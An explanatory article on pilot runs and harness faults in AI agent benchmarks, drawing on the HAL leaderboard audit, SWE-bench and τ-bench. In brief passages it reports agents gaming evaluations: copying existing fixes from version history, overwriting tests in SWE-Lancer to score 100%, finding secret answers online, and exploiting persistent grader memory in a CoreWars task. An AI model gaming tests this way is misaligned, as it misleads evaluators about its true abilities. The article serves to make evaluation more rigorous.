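# Pilot runs before counted rounds of AI agent evaluation

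## What is a pilot run, and how does it differ from a counted round?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take many steps and use tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Companies, universities and government institutes evaluate agents by setting them tasks and counting how many they solve. Software prepares each task, starts the agent, grades its work and stores the record. A fault in that software can produce a wrong score that looks normal. A pilot run is a rehearsal of the whole procedure, and its outcomes do not enter the reported result. The counted round is the real measurement, carried out afterwards under fixed rules.

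Pilot runs matter more as evaluations become more expensive. In a 2026 overview of agent evaluation, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues give the example of ExploitBench, a benchmark on which testing several agents used up credits worth tens of thousands of dollars, not counting the hours that engineers spent on the infrastructure.

### One run, from task to stored score

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task (some papers call it a trial or an episode). For example, in a sample task from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a coding agent has to fix a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty, and each attempt by the agent is a run.

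The task exists before the agent does anything. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists four parts for each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work: a written instruction, a sandboxed workspace, a test script and a reference solution (a known correct answer). For the login task, these would be a description of the bug, a copy of the program's code, tests that try empty and missing passwords, and a patch that fixes the bug.

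The evaluation software, called the harness, then runs the task. *DocOps* (2026), a document-editing benchmark, describes the steps followed by Harbor, a harness that several benchmarks share. Harbor builds or reuses a container image (a packaged copy of the files and programs that the task needs), mounts the workspace, launches the agent in isolation, collects the agent's submission and runs the grader.

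The agent works between launch and collection. A model on its own answers one prompt and stops. The scaffold, the part of the agent around the model, lets it take a series of actions. It sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, such as opening the file that handles passwords. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the result. This loop continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or steps. The transcript stores the full record, including outputs, tool calls and intermediate results.

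The grader, which may be code, another model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. For the login task, it is mainly code that runs the tests against the repaired program. The agent's closing message is poor evidence compared with the test results. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

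The record comes last. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, has a harness that starts from the agent's finished patch. Its listed steps are preparing the container, applying the patch, running the project's tests, grading and reporting. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, each task then has its own folder with the verdict, the full test output, the harness's log, the script that ran the tests and the patch itself. A summary file gives separate counts of tasks whose patch made the required tests pass, tasks whose tests ran but did not pass, empty patches, and tasks where an error prevented any result. Only the first two groups were graded, and their share of all runs, the graded fraction, is worth reading before the score.

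### Two meanings of "harness"

The literature uses "harness" both for the evaluation software and for the software around the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of a question posted after a machine-learning conference where no two people explained "harness" and "scaffold" the same way. It uses "scaffolding" for the prompts, the tool descriptions and the management of what the model remembers, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop. It also notes that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model, and it mentions an "eval harness", which runs a fixed set of scenarios and records metrics. Anthropic distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness (or scaffold)". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* discusses harness effects on Terminal-Bench scores,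 by which it means the effects of differences between agents.

Using "scaffold" for everything around the model and "harness" for the evaluation software avoids ambiguity, and the distinction matters for pilot runs. The score should reflect a scaffold that gives up too early, because that is a weakness of the agent, but not a harness that never delivers the instruction, because that has nothing to do with the agent. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a large evaluation across many benchmarks, used this distinction to decide which runs to repeat. It repeated a run when infrastructure or configuration had caused the error, and let the failure stand when the agent's own behaviour had caused it.

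### Pilot run and counted round

In a pilot run, evaluators run agents through the procedure they plan to use, examine the output and fix any problems. A pilot run usually includes many individual runs. The counted round is the set of runs whose recorded passes and fails make up the reported result.

In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) ran a pilot before the counted round. The counted round gave sixteen sessions of one AI agent a database of 12,499 porous crystals and up to a week to find the best one for storing methane. In the pilot, two other agents tested the apparatus for 65.5 hours on a smaller database of 1,731 structures. The pre-registration, a plan lodged in advance, excluded both agents from the analysis. They exposed more than a dozen faults of one kind, including a set-up program that would have supplied the wrong database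 while reporting success. Kim repaired the apparatus and, before the counted round, sealed the group assignment, budgets, scoring rubric and analysis plan with a public cryptographic fingerprint, so that any later change would be visible.

| | Pilot run | Counted round |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find faults in the tasks, harness, grader and records | Measure how well the agent performs |
| What evaluators may change | Anything, including tasks, code, limits and the planned analysis | Nothing that could move an outcome, unless a rule written beforehand allows it |
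| Who may see outcomes | Everyone working on the evaluation | Ideally, until the runs are complete, nobody who can still alter the rules or the analysis |
| What ends it | The procedure passes checks set in advance, or the evaluators give up the plan | The planned runs are complete, or a stopping rule written beforehand applies |
| What happens to the data | Evaluators keep them as a record of how the procedure developed, outside the result | All of them enter the result, apart from exclusions that the rules already provide for |

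The row on who may see outcomes is the hardest to follow exactly, because someone has to monitor the system during a counted round. Much of that monitoring can be done without looking at scores. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, for example, the warning signs were missing transcripts, token counts of zero (tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write) and sudden jumps in errors. Kim amended the analysis after the main campaign had ended, but filed the amendment before reading any of the agents' reports.

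Evaluators keep pilot data separate from counted data mostly by labeling it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to tag every log to show whether it came from a debugging, development or final test run. It also advises them to start with small runs on part of the data and to launch the full run only when they are confident that the configuration is right. Agent evaluations are formally outside the guidance's scope, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

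A run is a pilot if the evaluators decide beforehand that its outcomes will not count. Pilots go by many names. Kim's was a "smoke phase", and the Network writes of "debugging runs". The US defence research agency DARPA scheduled three unscored "exhibition rounds" and one scored round in 2025 for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between automatic systems that find and patch security holes.

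### What a pilot run is not

A smoke test checks only whether the system starts and completes a minimal job. *HARBOR* (2026), a paper on tuning scaffolds automatically (which is separate from the Harbor software), describes one that takes about four minutes on a single task and runs before the full evaluation of 89 tasks. This is a sensible precaution, but it can miss a grader that rejects correct answers, because such a grader still starts normally. The first phase of *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* falls between a smoke test and a pilot. The team ran 1% of the tasks with every pairing of model and scaffold and checked whether the environment started, the agent received the right instruction, the grader ran, and the score and transcript were saved. A second phase covered 10% of the tasks, and the full evaluation followed. Kim's "smoke phase" was effectively a pilot, since it took 65.5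 hours and used working agents.

Unlike piloting, tuning keeps the evaluation fixed and changes the agent until it does better. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), for example, the researchers split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 for development and 53 for the final test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. They did all their trial and error on the 36 development tasks, using the benchmark's official harness. This split keeps tuning from inflating the final score, since an agent tuned on particular tasks will look better on those tasks than on new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists adjusting prompts and settings on the data used for the final result among the most common and consequential mistakes in measuring model capabilities.

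Evaluators use a pilot run to repair the evaluation. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that build evaluations, describes such a repair by an agent called Astra. A candidate scored 11 out of 12 in Astra's pilot, and the result exposed a requirement that the question hadn't stated. Astra rewrote the question and, after a later audit, loosened a grading rubric that had been too strict. A lost point in a pilot can come from the agent, the question or the grader, and somebody has to read the transcript to find out which.

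When the same pilot serves both purposes, it is easy to read too much into its scores. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a set of experiments on small coding agents, used pilots to find versions of the agent that did not work at all. The pilots "ranked nothing". This was prudent, because the version with the best pilot result, 7 of 15 tasks, solved fewer runs than the unmodified baseline in the next stage.

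Companies also use "pilot" for a trial deployment, in which a limited group of staff or customers works with an agent for some weeks before the company decides whether to adopt it. This is close to the opposite of a pilot run, because the users are real, mistakes have real consequences, and the company wants to know the outcomes. A trial deployment also tests whether the agent works in a specific use. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent can show a capability in the laboratory and still meet limits in such a use.

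### Where the practice comes from

Agent evaluators took the word "pilot" and much of the idea from older fields. Sociologists use small preliminary studies to find flaws in a design before the main research, and medical researchers have the most developed rules for such studies. *A tutorial on pilot studies* (Thabane, Ma and colleagues, 2010) sorts the reasons for a pilot into process (whether the study can recruit and keep its patients), resources, management and science (including safe doses and how much results vary). Some of its questions would apply unchanged to an agent evaluation, such as whether the data-capture software can read the data and whether anyone forgot to record an important value.

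A pilot in this tradition has its own success criteria, which concern procedure. One of the tutorial's examples is the pilot for a trial on preventing blood clots in critical care. Its criteria included that 98.5% of patients receive the study drug within 12 hours of randomisation and that at least 90% have their ultrasound scans at the specified times. None of the criteria concerned whether the drug worked. The pilot could then lead to one of four decisions: stop, continue with a changed protocol, continue unchanged with close monitoring, or continue unchanged.

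*CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) extends medicine's standard checklist for reporting randomised trials to cover pilots. It defines a pilot trial as a smaller version of all or part of a future trial, run to learn whether that trial can and should go ahead, and how. It advises against formally testing whether the treatment works, because a pilot has a different purpose and is usually too small for such a test. The methods guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* takes the same position and ties the size of a pilot to its stated purpose.

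Researchers have not always kept to this distinction. Thabane and colleagues complain that pilot reports often stress statistical significance instead of feasibility, and that most of the pilot proposals they had reviewed for an ethics board lacked clear criteria for success. They also object to calling a study a pilot because money ran short or a student did it. Likewise, a ten-task agent evaluation that supplies a published score is a small counted round, even if it is labeled a pilot.

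Agent evaluators can repeat a pilot run more easily than doctors can, because they can restart the same agent on the same task in a clean container. The repeat takes money and time but requires no new patients. Being able to rerun the task also lets evaluators keep making repairs after they have seen a score they dislike. A repair is just engineering until outcomes count, but after that it is also a choice about the result, because the people making it can see which way the score will move.

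## How can a faulty harness produce a believable score?

A fault at any step, from setting up the task to storing the record, can change the score and still leave it plausible, so the score alone doesn't show whether the harness worked. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), an audit of one widely used agent benchmark, treats the harness as software that needs testing, because otherwise people will mistake a change in the harness for a change in the agent.

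### Two conditions for a valid score

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for trusting a score. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the runs in which the agent solved the task and fails the others.

Task validity and correct grading can each fail while the other holds. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench, but the test environment apparently contained each project's complete version history, including changes made after the bug report. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the model read the existing fixes. A grader is right to pass such a run because the repaired program works, but task validity has failed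 because copying a fix takes less skill than finding one.

In the opposite case, the task is sound but the verdict is wrong. This happened with a bug in seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The library mishandled missing values when it fitted a curve to pairs of numbers, x and y. The SWE-bench test covered only data in which x and y were missing from the same rows. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately and stopped with an error if the lists then differed in length. The patch passed the test, although it still breaks when only one of the two values is missing.

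Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten open-source agent benchmarks, most of which leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in how they reported results.

These counts need some care because one missed item was enough to put a benchmark among the seven. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, is included for task validity because its prompt does not state the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs, is included because an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any work. The measured effects also varied widely. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, grading faults inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%. On KernelBench, where models write code for graphics processors, the inflation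 was about 31 percentage points because the tests varied the numbers in the input but never its shape or memory layout. These findings describe the benchmarks as of 2025, and later versions may have fixed some of the faults.

### What wrong verdicts do to a score

Suppose an agent truly solves a share p of its runs. The grader passes a share a of the solved runs and a share b of the unsolved ones. The rate of false fails (solved tasks graded as unsolved) is then 1 − a, and the rate of false passes (unsolved tasks graded as solved) is b. The observed score is

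observed score = ap + b(1 − p)

Let p be the share of runs that actually succeed, a the share of those successes that the grader passes, and b the share of failures that it passes. A perfect grader has a = 1 and b = 0, so the score equals p. Suppose instead that p = 0.40, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The grader correctly passes 36% of all runs and wrongly passes 6%, which gives a score of 0.42. It also wrongly fails 4%, so a tenth of its verdicts are wrong. The score is only two percentage points too high because the false passes and false fails nearly cancel out.

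| True success rate | Observed score with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 |

This grader scores weak agents too high and strong agents too low. It distorts comparisons between agents more than it distorts single scores near the middle of the range. The difference between two agents' scores is (a − b) times the true difference, so every gap shrinks by a fifth in this example. Agents that solve 40% and 60% of their runs score 42% and 58%, so a gap of 20 points becomes 16. The number of runs needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so evaluators would need about 1.6 times as many runs.

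Zhu and colleagues apply a special case of the formula in an example on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. They assume that correct and wrong answers are misgraded at the same rate e, which gives a measured score of e + (1 − 2e)p. They set e at 11.65%, the share of reference answers found to be wrong in a re-check of 500 tasks. At that rate, a true gap of 20 points would shrink to about 15.

Anyone who knew a and b could undo the distortion, since p = (observed score − b)/(a − b), but usually nobody knows them. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) looked for evidence of grader accuracy in five configurations of four well-known agent benchmarks and could not quantify it for any configuration. Three of the benchmarks grade with a single fixed rule and have no second rater to compare it with. The fourth relies partly on a language model as grader, and no one has published a comparison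 of that grader with human judgement.

Audits can fill some of the gap. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined runs that benchmarks had marked as failed and found that reliability depended on the kind of grader. It detected no wrong verdicts among 24 fails from WorkArena, which grades runs with programs that inspect the system's final state. That is a small sample, and an audit of fails does not measure *a* directly. In the example above, the grader fails 10% of the solved runs, but these make up only about 7% of all fails. Such an audit also gives no estimate of *b*, which requires examining the passes.

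### Where faults arise

The formula describes wrong verdicts, but many faults take effect before the verdict and change p itself, because the harness hinders the agent or gives it help it should not have.

The earliest faults that can produce a believable but wrong score are in the task set-up. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard based at Princeton University, includes the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer who wants to book, change or cancel a flight. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. The simulated customer is also part of the set-up, and Caban cites a study of τ-bench's retail tasks in which success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer.

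A task can also break after its release. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some of them on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, which lowered a leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 points.

Some set-up faults are harder to notice because they aren't in anything the evaluators wrote. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether agents prefer Azure, the company's own cloud service, when the instruction names no provider. The harness ran under a user account called "azureuser", and that name appeared in every file path the agent saw. The agent chose Azure, and the evaluators could not tell whether it would have done so under a different account name. In other tests, where folders had names such as "poc" (proof of concept) or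 "demo", agents skipped login checks and simplified error handling, as if the code were disposable.

Leftover state is a problem because every run should start from the same clean condition. KernelBench's harness ran the reference program and then the agent's program in the same process, so the correct result was still in the graphics processor's memory when the agent's program started. BIRD's harness neither opened its database as read-only nor restored it between runs, so one run could alter the data for the next. State can also persist within a single grading procedure. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a strong program for CoreWars, a game in which programs fight each other. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), the harness played 100 rounds against each opponent and kept the programs' memory from round to round. The agent wrote a program that tried two stock strategies,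 recorded which one won and used it for the remaining rounds. Writing such a program suited the grading command well, but it was not the skill the task was meant to test.

An agent can get access to answers through the files, the network or the scaffold. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but anyone could list or overwrite the archive's contents without the password. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites agents in hacking contests that found the secret strings in online blogs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports a leak through the scaffold. The team had spent about $1,000 on runs with a scaffold from τ-bench's official repository before they found that the scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test itself, and they discarded the results. The problem was not visible in the scores,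 and the team found it only when they used language models to search the transcripts.

The connection to the model is another weak point, because most evaluators reach models over the internet through a hosting company. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes an experiment that sent the same science questions to the same open models through different hosts. Some hosts refused requests when too many arrived. Others returned empty or cut-off replies, or applied a lower length limit than they advertised. One never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the "low", "medium" and "high" settings all gave the same performance. GLM-4.6's accuracy ranged from about 80% with the best hosts to below 40% with the worst, according to the chart that The Decoder reproduced. Part of this spread arose because Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer after repeated errors.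 In its regular evaluations, it normally clears such errors before reporting a score.

Agent evaluations are more exposed to failed requests than these question-and-answer tests, because one run can involve dozens of requests. If each request fails 1% of the time and the scaffold never retries, about 40% of runs with 50 requests will hit at least one failure. Kapoor and colleagues observed that when an agent hits a request limit and neither retries nor reports it, the run can fail silently, and the harness then records a wrong answer. They also found faults that produce no failed requests. One host began to serve a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name, and a service that passes requests on to several hosts could switch between more and less compressed copies of a model from one request to the next.

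Limits on time, tokens and memory can end a run for reasons unrelated to the task. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google's cloud service, up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The harness stopped any container that exceeded the memory listed in the task's specification, even for an instant. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Between those two extremes, the error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the score rose by 6 points.

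Raising the limit to three times the specification removed most of the errors but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that limit, the score rose faster than the errors fell, since agents could use memory-intensive approaches. A generous limit therefore changes what the evaluation measures, and a high error rate alone does not show how far the score is wrong.

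The event that triggers grading is easy to overlook. In an interactive task, the grader usually starts when the agent or the simulated user takes a specific action, such as calling a tool that closes the conversation. If that never happens, the grader doesn't run, and the harness usually records a failure. A harness can also give credit for missing work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* describes an agent that was supposed to summarise a book chapter but stopped after reading the file. The harness's own check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring code still awarded full marks.

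A logging fault may leave the score unchanged but corrupt the records evaluators use to check it, such as costs, token counts and transcripts of the agent's actions.

### Three errors on one leaderboard

HAL's team specializes in agent evaluation and built a shared harness partly to eliminate common bugs. The team also publishes complete records of its runs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recomputed parts of the leaderboard from those records, without running any agents, and found three errors, which the HAL maintainers have since confirmed.

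The most serious problem concerned grading. HAL had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and HAL's own all-purpose Generalist. Liu compared them on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. The Generalist scored 0.30, 13 points below Tool-Calling, so a reader could easily conclude that an all-purpose scaffold does much worse on specialised work.

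The gap came from how conversations ended. τ-bench grades a run only after the conversation has closed, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist works through the task, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually does not answer with the stop marker. In those runs, unless the agent had transferred the customer earlier, the harness stored a zero without comparing the database with the reference. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

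Liu replayed the agents' actions from the ungraded runs in a copy of the environment and applied the benchmark's rule. The Generalist's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and Tool-Calling's barely changed, which left the two agents tied.

Not all of this rise is good evidence of skill, because most of it came from tasks in which the reference solution only looks up information. The benchmark passes these tasks whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing passes some of them. The same rule helped Tool-Calling, so the comparison between the scaffolds is fair, but 0.43 is not a clean measure of ability. The tasks that require a change to the database give firmer evidence. On those, the Generalist rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and in each of the 23 ungraded runs that passed, the agent had made the required change but the leaderboard had counted the run as a failure.

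The stop marker is a convention between the simulator and the harness, and a real customer whose booking was changed correctly would not notice its absence. This weakens the argument that ending a conversation properly is part of the job and that the Generalist deserved its zeros. The two scaffolds also differ in other ways, such as how many steps they may take and where they find the airline's policy, and Liu's correction does not remove those differences.

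The cost error arose in HAL's logging library. When a scaffold calls a model through an intermediate layer of software, the library records both the outer and inner calls with the same token count, and HAL's code added up all the records. In 70 of the 134 runs with logs, the reported usage was exactly double the true figure, and in 46 it was correct. One row listed a cost of $149.98 for a run that had cost $74.99. Either price is believable for fifty customer-service conversations. HAL's team had removed such duplicates from the transcripts it prepared for its own analysis, but the code for the cost column still counted them.

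The remaining error mixed the grader's actions with the agent's. The grader determines the correct final database by resetting the data and carrying out the reference solution in the same environment the agent used. That environment keeps a list of every action, and HAL stored the whole list as the agent's. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of these records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete reference solution.

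This did not change any score, but it makes the transcripts less reliable as evidence. Among records with at least two substantive reference actions, replaying the stored actions gave the recorded verdict in only 70%, compared with 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions. Cutting off the end of each record would not reliably remove those actions, because they are sometimes in the middle. Anyone who counted the agent's steps from these records, or trained another model on them, would partly be using the grader's behaviour.

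### Why nothing raised an error

The harness reported no errors in these cases because it could process everything it encountered. It stored a zero for an ungraded run, and zero is a valid score. It added up token counts that were each correct, and it saved a well-formed list of actions that had all taken place. Each result also fell within the range a reader would expect.

Liu points out that each of the underlying decisions was sensible on its own. Computing the reward at the end is the natural way to grade a conversation. Adding up all the records is an obvious way to avoid missing a call, and replaying the reference solution in the real environment is the most faithful way to find the correct final state. The errors came from combining parts that different people had written at different times, so a reviewer who read any one part would probably have approved it. A checklist for benchmarks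 misses such faults for the same reason. Zhu and colleagues found nothing wrong with τ-bench's set-up on any of their ten items for task validity, and the trouble with the Generalist began only when HAL connected a scaffold that ended its conversations differently.

Ordinary variation between runs can also hide a fault. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and found that a score based on one run per task can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is selected. A fault that lowers an agent's score by three points therefore looks like bad luck. Even the 13-point gap on HAL aroused no suspicion, perhaps because it was reasonable to expect one. Kapoor and colleagues had found that specialised scaffolds usually beat the Generalist on two other benchmarks, where Liu's correction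 does not apply.

Finding such faults requires checking the records behind the score. Liu found each of the three by recomputing a published figure from more detailed records and comparing the two. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unread transcripts among the common silent causes of misleading scores.

### Faults that strike some agents more than others

A fault that affects every agent equally does limited damage to a ranking. If a and b are the same for every agent and a is larger than b, the gaps between scores shrink but the order stays the same, apart from chance. Doubling every cost would likewise change only the scale. A fault that affects some agents more than others can make equally good agents appear different or reverse the order of agents that do differ.

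The HAL case fits the formula closely. If we take the benchmark's own rule as the truth and assume that both scaffolds solve 43% of their runs, the difference in a explains the whole 13-point gap between their scores. If the harness grades nearly everything for Tool-Calling, a is close to 1 and the score is about 0.43. For the Generalist, the missing verdicts lower a to about 0.7 and the score to 0.30.

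The fault also affected some models more than others. This table gives Liu's figures for the nine models on the 41 tasks, ordered by how much the Generalist gained from full grading.

| Model | Tool-Calling, all runs graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 8 |
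| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 14 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 20 |

GPT-4.1 and o3 both had a published score of 0.20 under the Generalist, but full grading puts them 11 points apart. Each Generalist figure is based on only 40 to 82 runs, so the table is a poor guide to which model is better. Still, the same fault lowered one model's score by 7 points and another's by 20. Across all 27 runs of the benchmark under the two scaffolds, full grading reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs.

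The cost error was uneven for a similar reason. Whether a run's cost was counted twice depended on the software path between scaffold and model. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs of the simplest scaffold had correct costs, while most runs of the other two scaffolds were shown at about twice their true cost. HAL plots accuracy against cost to show which agents give good value, and uneven doubling makes that comparison unreliable.

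Limits and connections also favour some agents over others. In one Terminal-Bench task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some agents start by installing a large set of standard Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Agents that write the mathematics from scratch are unaffected. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours per task, and the strongest models now rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit the time limit or the limit on output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not turned on a setting for longer outputs that might have helped, so the score may partly reflect that choice as well as the model's wordiness.

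When a fault affects some agents more than others, adding runs reduces random variation but leaves the false difference in place, so the difference looks more certain. The risk is greatest for agents that differ from those the harness was built around, such as a scaffold that closes conversations in its own way or a new model that hosts do not yet serve properly. Epoch AI found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving the newer GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3. New models are also the ones that evaluators are in the greatest hurry to test.

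## Why not correct the results after the counted round?

Evaluators can correct some faults after a counted round but not others, as the HAL leaderboard shows. Liu could supply the verdicts missing from the Generalist's runs because the harness had stored the agents' actions. Liu also re-graded the runs of Few-Shot, the scaffold whose worked examples included tasks from the test, but no score changed. The original grades were correct for what the agents did, and evaluators cannot tell from the records what the agents would have done without the examples.

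Re-grading can replace a wrong verdict on a sound run, but it cannot repair a run in which the agent saw a leaked answer or had a broken tool. An agent with a broken tool might have failed even if the tool had worked. Kapoor and colleagues searched transcripts from three HAL benchmarks and found at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. They could not tell how many of these tasks would have succeeded without the obstacles, because an agent that gets past one problem may fail at the next. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at each obstacle, remove the obstacle and let the agent continue, which was beyond their budget.

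An evaluator who discovers a flaw in a completed round can choose among four repairs or combine them.

| Repair | What it can restore | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Re-grade stored runs | Correct verdicts, if the records are complete | Runs in which the fault changed what the agent saw or could do |
| Drop affected runs or tasks | A result without the known bad data | The lost information, and sometimes the balance between easy and hard tasks |
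| Run the agents again | Sound runs under a repaired harness | A model version that is no longer available |
| Publish a warning | Readers' caution | A usable number |

### Re-grading stored runs

Re-grading takes little compute because no agent has to run again, but it is a new measurement and can have its own faults. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has a command for re-grading saved runs under newer rules, and Liu tried it on the benchmark's public files.

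The banking tasks were corrected well. In release 1.0.1, the maintainers fixed the grading and warned users that old and new scores were not comparable. Liu checked stored runs from before and after the fix and found no pass that had become a fail. Even so, the fix reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Anyone who had chosen a model from the earlier ranking had relied partly on grading errors.

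An earlier release changed the grading criteria of 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and its list of changes included no warning about comparability. Liu applied the new criteria to 800 stored runs, and 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped ranks. The new scores may well be more accurate, but they are comparable only with other re-graded scores.

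On the telecom tasks, the re-grading went wrong. Some stored runs used "solo mode", in which the agent works without a simulated customer and operates the customer's tools itself. The command detected this mode by checking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools. Each replayed call to one of those tools returned a "not found" message. The command printed a warning but still reported a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A file from the agent whose name the command checked for kept its original score, which confirmed the cause.

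A collapse of that size is easy to spot when the old score is available, but a five-point drop might look like the effect of stricter grading. Liu recommends that a re-grading command list every verdict it changes and stop when too many replayed actions return results that differ from the originals.

Liu's audit also needed a correction. In the first version, in September 2026, Liu identified graded runs by looking for the grader's actions at the end of each record. This missed 73 Generalist runs in which those actions were in the middle, and Liu published revised figures in November.

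### Dropping runs or tasks

HAL's team dropped the Few-Shot results. In a notice dated 8 December 2025 on the leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline*, the team explained the leak and pointed readers to the Tool-Calling scaffold. No fixed deduction could have corrected the scores. In Liu's figures, GPT-4.1 scored 22 points higher with Few-Shot than with Tool-Calling, while DeepSeek V3 scored 16 points lower. The scaffolds also differ in other ways, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the leak.

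Removing individual runs is riskier than removing a whole scaffold, which at least treats all its models alike. Faults rarely affect runs at random, so removing the affected runs can skew the score. Suppose that, without faults, an agent would solve 45 of 50 easy tasks and 15 of 50 hard ones, for a true score of 60%. Hard tasks take longer, so a fault that affects long runs might spoil 20 of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. If the evaluators drop those 20 runs and the agent solves 30% of the remaining hard tasks, it has 54 successes in 80 runs, or 67.5%. An equally able but faster agent that avoided the fault would still score 60% and appear worse.

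Evaluators can avoid this imbalance by dropping the same tasks for every agent. HAL's team dropped the 24 airline tasks that had known faults. Its page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the other 26, with every metric recomputed, and the results for all 50 remain available under *τ-bench (airline, original)*. The smaller set gives a fairer but less precise comparison, since each task now counts for almost four percentage points instead of two.

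A benchmark with tasks removed is also a different test, and the ranking may change. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated audit to flag tasks in five benchmarks, then removed them. Scores moved enough to matter for rankings, even when it removed only the tasks with major faults. The paper recommends publishing the adjusted scores alongside the original ones.

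### Running the agents again

Only new runs can replace spoiled ones, but the same agent may no longer be available. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* could not regenerate its 4,320 stored runs, because the benchmark had no setting to reproduce its random choices and the company serving the models did not offer permanent versions. Kapoor and colleagues encountered the same problem when the DeepSeek R1 version changed without notice, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

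Cost also limits reruns. HAL's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and the team could afford only one run per task for most agents. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark because they expected that evaluation alone to cost about $20,000. Evaluators on such a budget will want to repeat only some runs, and how they choose them can bias the result.

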